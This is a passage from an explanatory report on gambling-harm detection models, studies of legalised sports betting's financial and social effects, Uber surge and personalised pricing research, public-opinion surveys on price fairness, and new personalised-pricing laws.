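PGSI answers are better labels, but they come only from people who agree to take a survey and answer honestly. The answers may also miss people whose problems are milder or come and go. Marionneau and colleagues conclude that existing models are good at finding the 1% or so of gamblers with severe problems, but unlikely to find those with milder ones.

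Companies' claims about their models are hard to check. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, found that vendors and operators advertised accuracy of more than 80%, 87% and more than 90%. The model in the worked example classifies 89.7% of customers correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 97% correctly.

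Many academic studies use another measure, the *AUC*, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a problem than to a randomly chosen person without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC doesn't account for how rare problems are. If the example model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate but 16% of customers were at risk, which is one estimate for people who play online casino games or slots, about 60% of its flags would be correct instead of 20%, yet its AUC could be the same.

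In other fields, researchers compare models by testing them on the same data, such as a shared set of 70,000 handwritten digits for programs that read handwriting. Gambling has no such test, and Ghaharian and colleagues propose creating one. They warn that without it, some companies may choose a model because it is cheap and easy to install. The test would also have to cover several companies and years, because models built for one brand or period often work less well in another. It would measure how well a model finds people at risk, but not whether anyone helps them.

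### Why the same data serve marketing better than protection

Some of the reasons are technical. A bonus model is much quicker to check than a model of harm, and marketing needs less precision. Suppose a £5 bonus makes one customer in five lose an extra £40. For every five bonuses, the company spends £25 and gains £40, so a model that is wrong about four customers in five still makes money.

An operator also sees only part of each customer's gambling. The heaviest gamblers in the British open-banking records used five or six gambling companies, compared with two for the median gambler. If someone loses £600 a month spread equally across six companies, each company sees a loss of only £100. This hardly matters for marketing, which only requires predicting what he will do on the company's own site. Cardoso, Barroso and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep technologies for responsible gambling* that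 data protection law may limit how much data companies can share with one another to detect harm.

But technical problems can't explain why companies did so little about the losses they could see. In the year that Patterns of Play covered, only a little over a third of customers who lost more than £2,000 received any message or call from the operator about safer gambling, and 0.8% received a phone call. Roughly 200,000 accounts received no such contact. The companies could have identified these customers from their losses alone, without a model. Many could probably afford their losses, but the companies could have called them to check.

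Customers generally gambled much less after a company phoned them. Part of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because companies tend to call people when their gambling is at its heaviest. Some customers may also have moved to another site, in which case the company lost revenue without protecting anyone. The risk of losing customers this way gives each company a reason to wait for its rivals to act first.

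Effective protection also costs a company money, because it reduces losses among the customers who provide most of the revenue. Fines give companies a reason to protect customers, but they have been small relative to revenue. British penalties totalled £188 million between 2017 and March 2023, or about £30 million a year across the industry. The seven operators in Patterns of Play took about £2.8 billion from online customers in a single year.

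The companies that use these models also control how they work. Marionneau and colleagues found that one product, Bet Buddy, offers the same customer-sorting algorithm for safer-gambling messages, promotions and customer retention. Another, Xuvi, lets each client decide which behaviour counts as problematic, so a company could set the threshold so high that the model flags almost no one. In one study of sports bettors, fewer than 1% ever crossed a risk threshold, although around 10% of online gamblers in England score as at least moderate-risk on the Problem Gambling Severity Index.

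DraftKings' doubts about predicting problem gambling have some basis, since the published models have serious weaknesses. But gambling companies hold most of the data needed to improve them. Only four of the 31 studies made their data public, mostly because the companies that supplied the records did not allow it. Marionneau and her co-authors would prefer that an independent authority run a single system to monitor customers across all operators. That would remove the operators' conflict of interest and show each person's total losses, but it would also give one body a detailed record of millions of people's gambling.

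## Before-and-after comparisons: surge pricing and legalised online betting

Account records can show who gambles heavily, but not how the same people would have fared if online betting had stayed illegal. Economists estimate this by measuring what changed in a place after it legalised online betting. Because other things change too, they usually subtract the change over the same period in a similar place that kept its old law, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

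In an invented example, State A legalises online betting and State B does not.

| Borrowers behind on their payments | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10.0% | 11.5% | +1.5 points |
| State B | 9.0% | 10.2% | +1.2 points |

The share rose in both states, perhaps because interest rates went up. The method counts only the difference between the two increases, 0.3 percentage points, as the effect of betting. It assumes that without the new law, A's share would have risen as much as B's, though the two can start at different levels. Researchers can check whether the shares moved together in earlier years, which would support the assumption but not prove it. If a large employer in A closed in the month that betting began, the method would wrongly count missed payments by people who lost their jobs as an effect of betting.

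Legalised betting in A can also affect the comparison state, B. If 0.1 points of B's rise comes from residents who drive across the border to bet, the true effect in A is 0.4 points.

US states legalised betting at different times, so researchers can combine many before-and-after comparisons. A local event, such as a factory closing in one state, then distorts the result less. But a state that legalised early makes a poor comparison for one that legalised later, because its residents' losses may still be growing. Newer versions of *difference-in-differences* avoid this problem, and *Gambling and Substance Use* (2026) applies one to health surveys.

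### When surge pricing stops

Surge pricing is dynamic rather than personalised, but it is the form of algorithmic pricing that economists have studied most closely, partly because outages let them compare the market with and without it. Early on January 1, 2015, Uber's surge system in New York failed for 26 minutes, and passengers who found a car paid the ordinary fare. Jonathan Hall and Cory Kendrick of Uber and Chris Nosko of the University of Chicago found that fewer than a quarter of requests led to a ride during the failure, and that waits became much longer. This was a single city on one of the busiest nights of the year, so it is weak evidence about ordinary days.

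*Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) describes the trap that makes waits grow so much. When the fare is too low, passengers quickly take all the nearby cars, and the app sends drivers to people further away. A driver who spends 5 minutes reaching each passenger and 15 minutes on the trip can complete three trips an hour. If reaching the passenger takes 15 minutes, he can complete only two, so even fewer cars are available.

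Another failure affected only the map that shows drivers where fares are high. Some drivers in ten cities lost the map while others kept it, and *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* compares the two groups. Seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go, drew them towards higher fares and had a clear effect on their revenue. So surge pricing moves drivers as well as putting off passengers. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) examines unusual surges at Reagan National Airport near Washington, D.C., which drivers may have learned to cause by making themselves unavailable.

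Outages don't show whether passengers would prefer a steady fare all year, because Uber would set that fare at a different level. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to model passengers, drivers and waiting times, then calculated what would happen if Uber had to choose one overall price level. For every $20 of fares, surge pricing left passengers about 71 cents better off, drivers 20 cents worse off and Uber's current profits 10 cents lower. Passengers at all income levels gained. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

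The system lowers Uber's current profits, but a company that wants to grow may accept that to keep passengers. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Castillo's January 2020 draft put passengers' gain at almost 7% of Uber's revenue and the October draft put it at 5.25%, compared with 3.57% in the published version. These gains are all small compared with the value of having the service at all. *Ride-hailing and urban transportation* cites an estimate that passengers get $1.60 of surplus for every dollar they spend on UberX.

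Air travel has a similar trade-off. In a model of US airline pricing published in 2022 by Kevin Williams, an economist at Yale, fares that start low and rise for late bookers let more people fly. Total surplus is higher than under a more restrictive pricing system, but late bookers pay for much of the gain. Like Castillo's study, this one uses a calculated alternative, because no airline returned to fixed fares to allow a direct comparison.

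Personalised prices look worse for passengers. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes research on Liftago, a Prague taxi app where drivers bid for each trip and passengers choose between cheaper and faster cars. The researchers used 1.9 million requests by 114,000 passengers to estimate how much each person would pay to save time. They calculated that personalised prices would raise total surplus by 5.2% but lower passengers' surplus by 2.5%, and that the platform and drivers would receive the gains.

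### British drivers after Uber changed its prices

Uber's British fares used to depend on time and distance, and the company took a fixed 25%. In early 2023 it began setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, starting in London. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. They used data protection law to obtain Uber's records on 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

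| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these earnings. Most of the fall in the first row came from drivers spending more time waiting between jobs. The two rows imply that drivers spent about 60% of their time on jobs in the year before the change and 53% in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

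Passengers paid more, and the amount left to Uber for each hour a driver spent on a job, after paying the driver, rose from £8.47 to £11.70, although the earlier figure comes from a period that includes the pandemic. Uber says its share has been stable for years, and in the records its average cut per trip was still 25%, but it took a larger share of expensive trips. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, for example, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. On some actual trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

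Binns and colleagues also trained models to predict a trip's pay. Models trained on data from earlier years predicted 2023 pay very poorly, but a model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay well. Drivers' earlier experience of which trips paid well was therefore no longer useful, though they could presumably learn this again.

Uber's cut was fixed before 2023, so the change in it is a direct result of the new system. The fall in pay is harder to attribute. The study has no comparison group, and Binns and his co-authors say they can't isolate the cause. Drivers in a workshop complained that thousands of new drivers had joined, which would lengthen waits under any pricing rule. The sample is also limited to people who signed up with an organisation that campaigns for drivers. Uber didn't extend the system to the rest of Britain until the summer of 2023, so a study with enough drivers outside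 London could have compared London with cities that stayed on the old rates for a few months longer.

### Savings and debt after betting became legal

US states legalised sports betting at different times, which has allowed much larger comparisons. In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) tracked the bank and card transactions of 230,171 households as 26 states launched online betting between 2018 and 2023. They left out counties bordering a state where betting was legal, to keep cross-border bettors out of the comparison group.

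About 8% of the households ever bet. Those that did deposited an average of $180 a quarter, and most made repeated deposits that grew over time. After legalisation, households' net investment in brokerage accounts fell by about 14% relative to that of households in other states. Each dollar deposited with a betting company reduced net investment by just under a dollar. Spending on lotteries and online poker did not fall, while spending on restaurants and cable television rose.

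Households with little savings did worst. Their credit card debt rose by about $368 relative to better-off households, or 8% of the average balance, and they overdrew their accounts more often. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026), Baker's model estimates that these households saved $3.07 less for each dollar they bet. That figure is hard to take literally, because people with little savings can't easily cut them by three times what they bet, and extra meals out would explain only part of the drop.

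To get the dollar-for-dollar estimate, Baker and his co-authors compared men with women, because men make about three-quarters of sports bets. If men's investments fall more than women's once betting becomes legal, betting is a likely reason. This works only if nothing else changed men's investing at the same time, and the period included a boom in trading by young men. The broader result has more support from a separate check of tax records covering all US filers, which shows that legalisation reduced the share of financially constrained households that owned stocks. The study appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026.

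### Credit scores and bankruptcy

*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) uses the credit reports of about 7 million Americans, which show whether people fail to repay. Its estimates have changed a great deal between versions. The Ford School quotes a 25–30% rise in bankruptcies from an early draft. Marquette Law School's *What the Research Shows about Mobile Sports Betting* (2025) gives a later figure of about 10%, or roughly 30,000 more bankruptcies a year, and reports that credit scores fell three times as much with online betting as with betting shops alone.

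The published version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* finds that legalising betting of any kind lowers the average credit score by 0.7 points, while adding online betting where betting shops already exist lowers it by about 12 points. It also finds increases in bankruptcies, debts in collection, and late payments on credit cards and car loans.

A 12-point drop in the average credit score is surprisingly big for a whole population. If only 8% of people bet, and nobody else's score changed, bettors' scores would have to fall by 150 points on average, on a scale from 300 to 850. If 16% bet, the drop would still have to be 75 points. Missing several payments can lower one borrower's score that much, but most bettors stake small amounts.

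*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026) found a much smaller effect in the New York Fed's sample of credit reports. The median credit score fell by about one point, and only after several years. The share of people at least 90 days late on a loan rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7%. Borrowers under 40 accounted for most of this rise. Their credit-card delinquency rate rose by about one percentage point and their car-loan delinquency rate by half a point. Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026) reports that neither team found a significant change in bankruptcies from legal betting in general, but Hollenbeck's team found one from online betting.

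Goss and Mangrum also measured betting across state lines. Betting apps check where the phone is, not where its owner lives, so people in a state without legal betting can drive over the border to bet. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, spending on betting rose by about 15% as much as in the legal states themselves, and the effect disappeared by 60 miles. But late payments in those counties rose by 0.18 points, almost 60% as much as in legal states. Goss and Mangrum take this to mean that financial distress spreads across borders more strongly than betting does. It could also mean that something other than betting was pushing up late payments in both places.

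Only about 3% of adults started betting regularly because of legalisation. Dividing the 0.31 points by that share implies that about one in ten new bettors fell seriously behind on a loan when they otherwise would not have. This assumes that the new bettors weren't already heading for financial trouble and that betting didn't harm anyone else's credit, such as a spouse's.

### The case against these studies

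Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, looked at simple totals instead. Edelstein (2025), in *New Study Challenges Common Negative Sports Betting Narrative*, reports that consumer bankruptcies fell by 40% between 2019 and 2024 in states that legalised mobile betting early, compared with 34% nationally. Credit scores rose by 1.8% both in those states and nationally. Mandel argues that the pandemic distorted the academic studies, because savings rose sharply during lockdowns and then fell sharply.

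His figures rule out a wave of bankruptcies large enough to dominate the totals, but not a 10% effect. If betting had raised bankruptcies by 10% in the early states, they would have fallen by about 45% without it instead of 40%. States differed by far more than that for other reasons. Bankruptcies fell by 49% in New Jersey, which has online betting, and by 28% in Alabama, which doesn't. This variation is also a reason for caution about the academics' estimates, because a small effect is hard to detect among such large differences.

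Walker and Evans, in *How Bad Sports Betting Research Can Lead to Bad Sports Betting Regulations*, criticise three working papers from 2024 that politicians and journalists often cited. According to The Blaze's *The myth of the online gambling epidemic*, one of their arguments is that economic distress came before legalisation. Struggling states might legalise betting to raise tax revenue, and researchers using this method would then wrongly attribute the distress to betting. Baker and colleagues tested a version of this and found that neither private-sector nor government growth predicted when a state legalised. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't directly test whether households were already in trouble.

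Kurt Rotthoff, an economist at Seton Hall University, makes two weaker objections, reported by Edelstein (2025) in *Seton Hall Prof Fires Back At Academia Slamming Legalized Sports Betting*. He says Baker's data cover states, not households, so they can't connect bets to falling investments, but Baker followed individual households' transactions. He also points out that the fall in credit scores that Hollenbeck found is no bigger than the movement in one person's score over a year. But individual ups and downs largely cancel out across millions of people, so even a small change in the average can be real.

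His argument about benefits is better. Legal bettors can sue for unpaid winnings instead of relying on an illegal bookmaker to pay, and states have collected almost $9 billion in tax. Some legal bets also replaced illegal ones. Studies of deposits count these bets as new gambling if the bettor used to pay a bookmaker in cash. Studies of debt avoid this problem, because a gambler who only changed bookmakers should be no further behind on his car loan.

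It is also unclear how much legal betting replaces other gambling. Mandel found that gambling's share of consumer spending barely changed between 2017 and 2024, which suggests that people moved money from one kind to another. In *Sports Betting, Lotteries, and State Revenues in the Post-PASPA Era*, Nedved, Nason and colleagues (2026) found no effect on lottery sales in 18 states. This is consistent with Baker's results, though Nedved, Nason and colleagues describe earlier evidence as mixed.

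### Violence, food and calls for help

For domestic violence, the strongest design looks at what happens after particular football games. Earlier research had found more violence against partners after the local professional team unexpectedly lost. Arnesen and Matsuzawa (2024), in *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence*, used police records from 2011 to 2022 and found that legal betting raised this effect by about 10 percentage points. The increase was larger in states with mobile betting and around paydays.

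The 10% rise in domestic violence applies only after unexpected losses. That makes it harder to attribute to other causes than a general rise would be, because a recession or a change in policing would have to matter especially on the days when a favourite loses.

A study in the *Journal of Sports Economics* reports much bigger effects. Rice University's *Legal sports betting linked to sharp increases in violent crime, study finds* puts the rise in crime at 30–70% from the start of a game until four hours after it ends, and the rise in assaults after unexpected results for the home team at up to 93%. Betting alone seems unlikely to have almost doubled assaults if, as Goss and Mangrum estimate, legalisation added only about 3% of the population to the number of active bettors. The end of pandemic restrictions on crowds could have contributed.

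Betting may also leave people with less to spend on food. Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026), in *Wagering the Bread Money*, found that the share of working-age adults without a degree whose households had enough to eat fell by 2.1% after legalisation. The effect lasted for three to five months during football seasons, which fits betting better than a general economic decline. They scaled this up to a 10.5% fall among active bettors by assuming that about a fifth of working-age adults without a degree bet.

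Evidence on illness and seeking help is thinner. Taylor and colleagues compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the change, and did not find that online gambling raised suicide rates. *Sports betting crime statistics*, a page on an advocacy site, quotes a 2024 study that found a 75% rise in calls to gambling helplines. Some of that rise may be because betting adverts usually display the number, so more people know it. Muniz-Fernandez, Humphreys and Ruseski, in *The Impact of Legalized Sports Betting on Divorce*, found that divorces rose, but they used yearly totals for whole states, which other changes can affect more than they would a comparison of game days.

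### Separating the algorithms from the phones

Legalisation brought phone betting, heavy advertising, rapid bets on the next play and algorithms that choose who gets a bonus, often within the same few months. All these studies measure the combined effect, so they can't show whether credit scores would have been much the same or much better if regulators had banned personalised bonuses from the first day.

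States that allow betting only in shops offer a partial test. UCLA Anderson Review counted eight such states at the end of Hollenbeck's study period, compared with 21 that had both shops and online betting and three that had only online betting. The gap between 0.7 and 12 points suggests that online betting causes most of the harm, even if 12 is too high. The textbook chapter *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets* explains that pooling shop-only and online states averages two very different effects. But apps are also faster and more convenient than shops, and would be open at 3 a.m. even without personalised offers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting.

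In *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* (2024, revised April 2026), McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur studied 1.2 million people in 23 states. New customers provided less than 12% of the extra spending after online launches, and their contribution faded within months, while returning customers' spending grew. Lower-income people were more likely to pass the researchers' warning level of 1% of income, and many did so repeatedly. Companies direct their bonuses and VIP offers at customers they want to keep, so one would expect this pattern if targeting worked, but also if betting were simply habit-forming.

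To isolate the effect of the algorithms, researchers would need a change that affected targeting but not the rest of the app. They could compare a state that bans personalised promotions with neighbours that still allow them, although companies might respond to a ban by sending more general offers. They could also compare states if a company started using a model in some before others. DraftKings' elasticity model scored casino players but not sports bettors, so if the company put it into regular use on a known date, researchers could compare how casino spending and sports betting changed among customers in the same states.

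A technical failure could be even more useful. When Uber's map went down for some drivers, the cars, passengers and fares were still there, so the map explained the difference in behaviour between drivers who had it and drivers who didn't. Betting companies' promotion systems presumably fail sometimes too, and someone with a company's logs could compare customers who missed their offers with similar customers who got them.

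Any study of targeting's effect should measure deposits and stakes rather than credit reports. If targeting caused a fifth of the rise in late payments that Goss and Mangrum found, its effect would be about 0.06 percentage points, which ordinary changes in a state's economy would easily hide.

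## Surveys: what people think fair and what gamblers report

Researchers have to ask people whether they think a price is fair or regret a bet, because credit reports and bank records don't contain this information. The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who replies.

### Charging more to people who need something

The classic study of fair pricing is *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), which reports telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver. In one question, a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of people called this unfair. In another, a shortage raises a grocer's costs by 30 cents a lettuce and he raises the price by the same amount, which 79% accepted. The researchers concluded that people feel entitled to the usual price and think the seller is entitled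 to his usual profit. People therefore accept a seller passing on a cost, but not charging more just because customers need the product more.

The question closest to personalised pricing is about a landlord who learns that his tenant has taken a job near the house and is therefore unlikely to move. He raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. Of the 157 people asked, 91% called this unfair. Like a pricing model, the landlord uses a fact about one person to estimate how much more that person will pay.

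People think the same extra cost is fairer when it looks like a lost discount. When a car dealer added $200 to the list price of a scarce model, 71% called it unfair, but only 42% did when a dealer who had been giving $200 off went back to the list price. Each version went to a separate group of about 125 people, so chance can't explain a gap this large. Dectech's *Dynamic Pricing* describes a similar result from July 2025. All 1,166 participants imagined paying a higher price than at other times, and they thought it fairer when the explanation was that prices are lower outside busy periods. A shop that wants to personalise prices without annoying people therefore has a good reason to set a high list price and send out coupons.

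### Personal discounts and personal surcharges

Recent surveys show the same difference. Consumer Reports asked 2,272 US adults in February whether each of four ways of setting theme park ticket prices was fair (*American Experiences Survey*, 2026).

| What the price of the same ticket depends on | Fair | Not fair | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How busy the park expects to be that day | 39% | 47% | 14% |
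| When the customer buys | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| How much the customer has spent at the chain's parks | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Personal information "such as race, income, or where they live" | 6% | 83% | 10% |

In April, Consumer Reports asked 2,183 adults which discounts it was acceptable for ride-hailing companies to give to only some customers. 52% accepted discounts based on habits, such as how often someone uses the service. Only 9% accepted discounts based on other personal data, such as gender, income or the type of phone, and 18% rejected any difference between customers. About half of people thus accepted past custom as a reason for a discount, but only 16% accepted it as a reason for a different ticket price. Some of that gap may be because the April question let people tick everything they accepted.

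The last theme-park question also mixes race, which most people think a seller should never use, with home address, which already affects many prices. *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing* (Heidary, van der Rest and Custers, 2024) avoided this problem by asking 727 Dutch consumers separately about each of 25 grounds for price differences.

Wording can also change the overall verdict. When Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans in December 2025 how personalised pricing compares with fixed pricing, only 37% thought it less fair, 30% thought it more fair, and the rest saw no difference. In May 2026, Groundwork Collaborative, which is campaigning for a ban, reported in *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) that nearly 80% of voters call it unfair for companies to set prices using personal data. GBAO's *Voters Say No To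 Digital Price Tags & Surveillance Pricing* (2026) surveyed 1,000 voters for UFCW, a union that represents grocery workers and also campaigns for a ban. It found 67% in favour of a ban, but on digital price tags and surveillance pricing together, so it doesn't show what people think of either one alone.

Most people surveyed about personalised pricing are probably hearing of it for the first time. Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports that almost nobody in three online groups knew about it beforehand, although some participants recognised dynamic pricing. Survey answers may therefore depend on the pollster's one-sentence description.

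People may still dislike a practice that is familiar, though. *Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports two Dutch surveys, of 1,233 and 1,202 people. A vast majority wanted to ban online price discrimination, but some pricing methods that companies had used for decades were almost as unpopular.

People may also want things that conflict. *Most UK shoppers oppose dynamic pricing for groceries* (Williams, 2026) reports that, of 2,000 UK adults surveyed, 88% wanted the best possible price and 82% wanted everyone to pay the same. A shopper who currently gets better coupons than most people can't have both. Groundwork Collaborative did ask about this trade-off, and 72% said they would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone got the same price.

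### What happens when shoppers are told

In the Dutch surveys, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that most people want shops to tell them when prices are personalised. Some laws now require this, but it may change little. OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* describes a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile in which notices did little to help people spot or understand personalised prices. The researchers could not confirm any effect on what people bought. Yet in a questionnaire, participants on average said that the practice is unfair and that governments should prohibit it.

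A notice doesn't necessarily make a price seem fairer either. *Fair or Unfair?* (Joung, Choi and Choi, 2025) tested signs warning restaurant customers about higher prices. The signs made the restaurant seem slightly more transparent but had no significant effect on perceived fairness, and customers reacted worse to surcharges than to plain price rises. Who sets the price may matter more. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2024), researchers told more than 350 people about an insurer whose prices depended on age, gender and social status. People thought this fairer if an algorithm set the prices than if a sales manager did, perhaps because an algorithm seems unprejudiced, though the Staples rule showed that this is a poor reason to trust one.

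Disclosure has a clearer effect when it tells people something they can use. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, repeatedly offered people a $10 Walmart gift card. The first price was $7. It rose by $1 each time they bought and fell by $1 each time they refused. Someone who values the card at $10 and buys in all four rounds pays $7, $8, $9 and $10, and so gains $6 in total. If he refuses the first offer and then buys three times, he pays $6, $7 and $8 and gains $9. (One participant in ten received the result of one round, picked at random, so a better total meant a better expected payment.)

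Some participants worked this out from the price changes and turned down cards they would otherwise have bought. More did so when Porat told them that their purchases could affect later prices. When he let people block or delete their data, they tended to hide their purchases and leave their refusals on record.

People who bargained this way sometimes refused a card that was worth more to them than its price. Such bargaining is also much harder outside a laboratory, where nobody sees a price respond so clearly to a single decision. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2023), a statistical model set prices from people's answers to a survey about themselves. Participants gave misleading answers, but with less success when the questions had little to do with the product. They also protected their privacy less in those cases. A shopper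 may guess that buying expensive wine affects the price they are offered for wine, but not that choosing fast delivery for infant formula affects it too.

### What gamblers say about offers

In the same February survey, Consumer Reports found that 45% of adults did not know that betting apps collect data such as how often people bet. Once told, 54% expected companies to use the data to encourage more or larger bets. But 75% of the sample had never used such an app, so these answers reflect the industry's reputation more than experience with the apps.

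The Gambling Commission asks young people more directly whether adverts or promotions have ever prompted them to spend money on gambling "when you were not otherwise planning to". In 2025, 7% of the 2,846 who had seen or heard any said yes, 82% said no and 10% didn't know. Among those who called themselves risk-takers, 13% said yes, compared with 4% of others. Wardle and colleagues' survey of British sports bettors found a similar pattern by score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI).

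To answer the question, people must judge what they would have done without the offer, which a company would need a randomised trial to find out. Someone who dislikes the idea of being influenced may say no, and someone ashamed of a loss may blame the free bet. The two measures also overlap, because the PGSI includes a question about betting more than one could afford. Anyone who remembers an unplanned bet as a mistake is likely to report both the unplanned bet and betting more than they could afford.

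Offers may cause gambling problems, but people who already have gambling problems also receive more offers. The Gambling Commission's *The impact of operator practices* (2025) says that anyone registered with an online operator is likely to get targeted offers unless they have opted out, and heavy gamblers tend to have more accounts. Suppose that any message has a 2% chance of prompting an unplanned bet, whoever receives it. A person with one account who gets 12 messages a month has a 22% chance of at least one such bet, while a person with five accounts who gets 60 has a 70% chance. If people with gambling problems were like the second person and everyone else were like the first, those with problems would be over three times as likely to report a prompted bet in a survey. The messages would still be causing bets, but the survey result would exaggerate how vulnerable these people are to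 each message.

The same problem affects a figure from the British charity GambleAware that children and young people who see the most gambling advertising are 2.3 times as likely to experience problem gambling. People who already gamble visit betting sites and watch more sport, so they see more adverts. Better evidence would come from following people from before their problems began, or from removing the messages at random, as the Australian opt-out trial tried to do. The Commission suggests combining interviews with operators' records of who received which offers, but this would need the operators' cooperation.

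### How many problem gamblers are there?

British surveys' estimates of the number of problem gamblers differ by a factor of about six. In the Gambling Commission's Gambling Survey for Great Britain, 2.7% of 19,714 adults scored 8 or more on the PGSI in 2024. The figure for 2025 was 2.4%, according to SBC News (2026), and the Commission describes the rate as stable over three years. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, told The Independent that two NHS surveys, one from 2021 and one published in June 2025, both put the rate at 0.4%. Gambling with Lives, a charity that supports families bereaved by gambling-related suicide, says in *New GSGB data* that the Commission's newer survey is the better measure and that 2.7% means about 1.4 million people. At 0.4%, it would be about 200,000.

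The Commission sends letters to random addresses asking people to answer its survey online or on paper, and about one in five do. The NHS surveys ask about gambling during a long health interview, in person or by phone, and a larger share take part. People who never gamble may be less likely to answer a letter about gambling, but that can't explain much of the gap. If half of all adults gamble and only they replied, a true rate of 0.4% would appear as 0.8%.

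People with gambling problems may also be more willing to reply than other gamblers, but that alone can't explain the gap between 0.4% and 2.4%. If a fifth of everyone else replied, the figure would be only about 2% even if every problem gambler in the country answered. So either the health surveys miss some problem gamblers, or some people in the newer survey score too high.

The health surveys probably miss some people with gambling problems. The interviewer may visit while a gambler's wife, who doesn't know about his debts, is in the room. The surveys usually let people fill in sensitive answers themselves, but this is still less private than answering alone on a phone. People in serious trouble may also be less willing to let an interviewer in.

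People who tick answers at random can also distort online surveys. Someone who says he gambles and then answers this way will score about 13 out of 27 on average, and will almost always pass 8. If one respondent in 50 did this, the share passing 8 would rise by about two percentage points, enough to explain the whole gap. Survey teams find and remove some of these answers, and nobody has shown that they are this common here.

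The Commission asked Patrick Sturgis, a survey expert at the London School of Economics, to review its methods. He warned in 2024 that the new survey might substantially overstate harm. The Commission says his later research supports its estimates. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two figures, and the gap is too wide for either side to treat its figure as settled.

The rate among betting companies' customers matters more for judging those companies than the rate among all adults. Both kinds of survey find a much higher rate among users of some products. In the first year of the Commission's survey, people who played online slots were six times as likely as gamblers in general to score 8 or more, according to AOL's *Harm from problem gambling in Great Britain 'may be eight times higher*.

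### Where answers and behaviour part

Surveys can find harm that scores and account records miss. The Gambling Commission found that 2% of people who scored 0 on the PGSI still reported possible financial consequences, such as spending less on everyday things. If 45% of adults gamble and score 0, that 2% is 0.9% of all adults, a third as many as scored 8 or more in 2024. Surveys can also record regret, but when the Commission asked gamblers how they felt about their gambling, 78% gave a positive or neutral answer. This supports the industry's argument that most customers enjoy gambling, but the figure counts each person equally, while most of the revenue comes from a few customers.

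Surveys are much worse at predicting what people will do. In the Talker Research survey, 66% said they would stop using a shop that charged them more because of their data. In GBAO's poll, 58% said they would be less likely to shop at a store that used digital price tags or surveillance pricing. In the OECD's experiment, people on average thought personalised pricing was unfair, but the notices had no confirmed effect on their buying.

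Someone can think a price is unfair and still consistently choose to pay it. If a ride is worth $30 to someone who thinks $20 is the fair fare, refusing to pay $25 costs her $5. Kahneman and his colleagues found that people will pay a little to punish unfairness. In one experiment, about three-quarters of students gave up $1 each by choosing to split $10 with someone who had treated another person fairly rather than $12 with someone who hadn't. In the telephone surveys, 68% said they would switch to a chemist five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily forced to close. But few shoppers know when a price is personal, and many have no equally good shop five minutes away to switch to.

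Companies sometimes respond to public opinion without waiting for customers to leave. For example, ZipRecruiter capped its personalised prices and Instacart ended its price tests.

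## Laws on personalised pricing

Lawmakers have also responded to public anger. Since 2025, US states and cities have passed seven laws or bills on personalised pricing, and the European Union and China acted earlier. Some of these laws make sellers disclose that a price is personal, some ban the practice for groceries, and the broadest ban it for almost everything, with listed exceptions. A separate group of laws restricts software that pools data from competing companies.

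| Place | Main rule | Sellers covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State (2025 act) | Disclose personalised prices | Most businesses | November 10, 2025 |
| Maryland | No higher personal prices for food | Large food shops and delivery services | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Ban, plus disclosure by other online sellers | Retail sellers and delivery services | July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries | Anyone selling groceries | August 1, 2027 |
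| Seattle | Ban for groceries | Large grocery retailers and delivery services | September 1, 2027 |
| New York State (One Fair Price Act) | General ban with exceptions | Most businesses | 180 days after becoming law; passed June 4, 2026 |
| New York City | General ban with exceptions | Most businesses | Not yet law; passed November 12, 2026 |

### Laws that require disclosure

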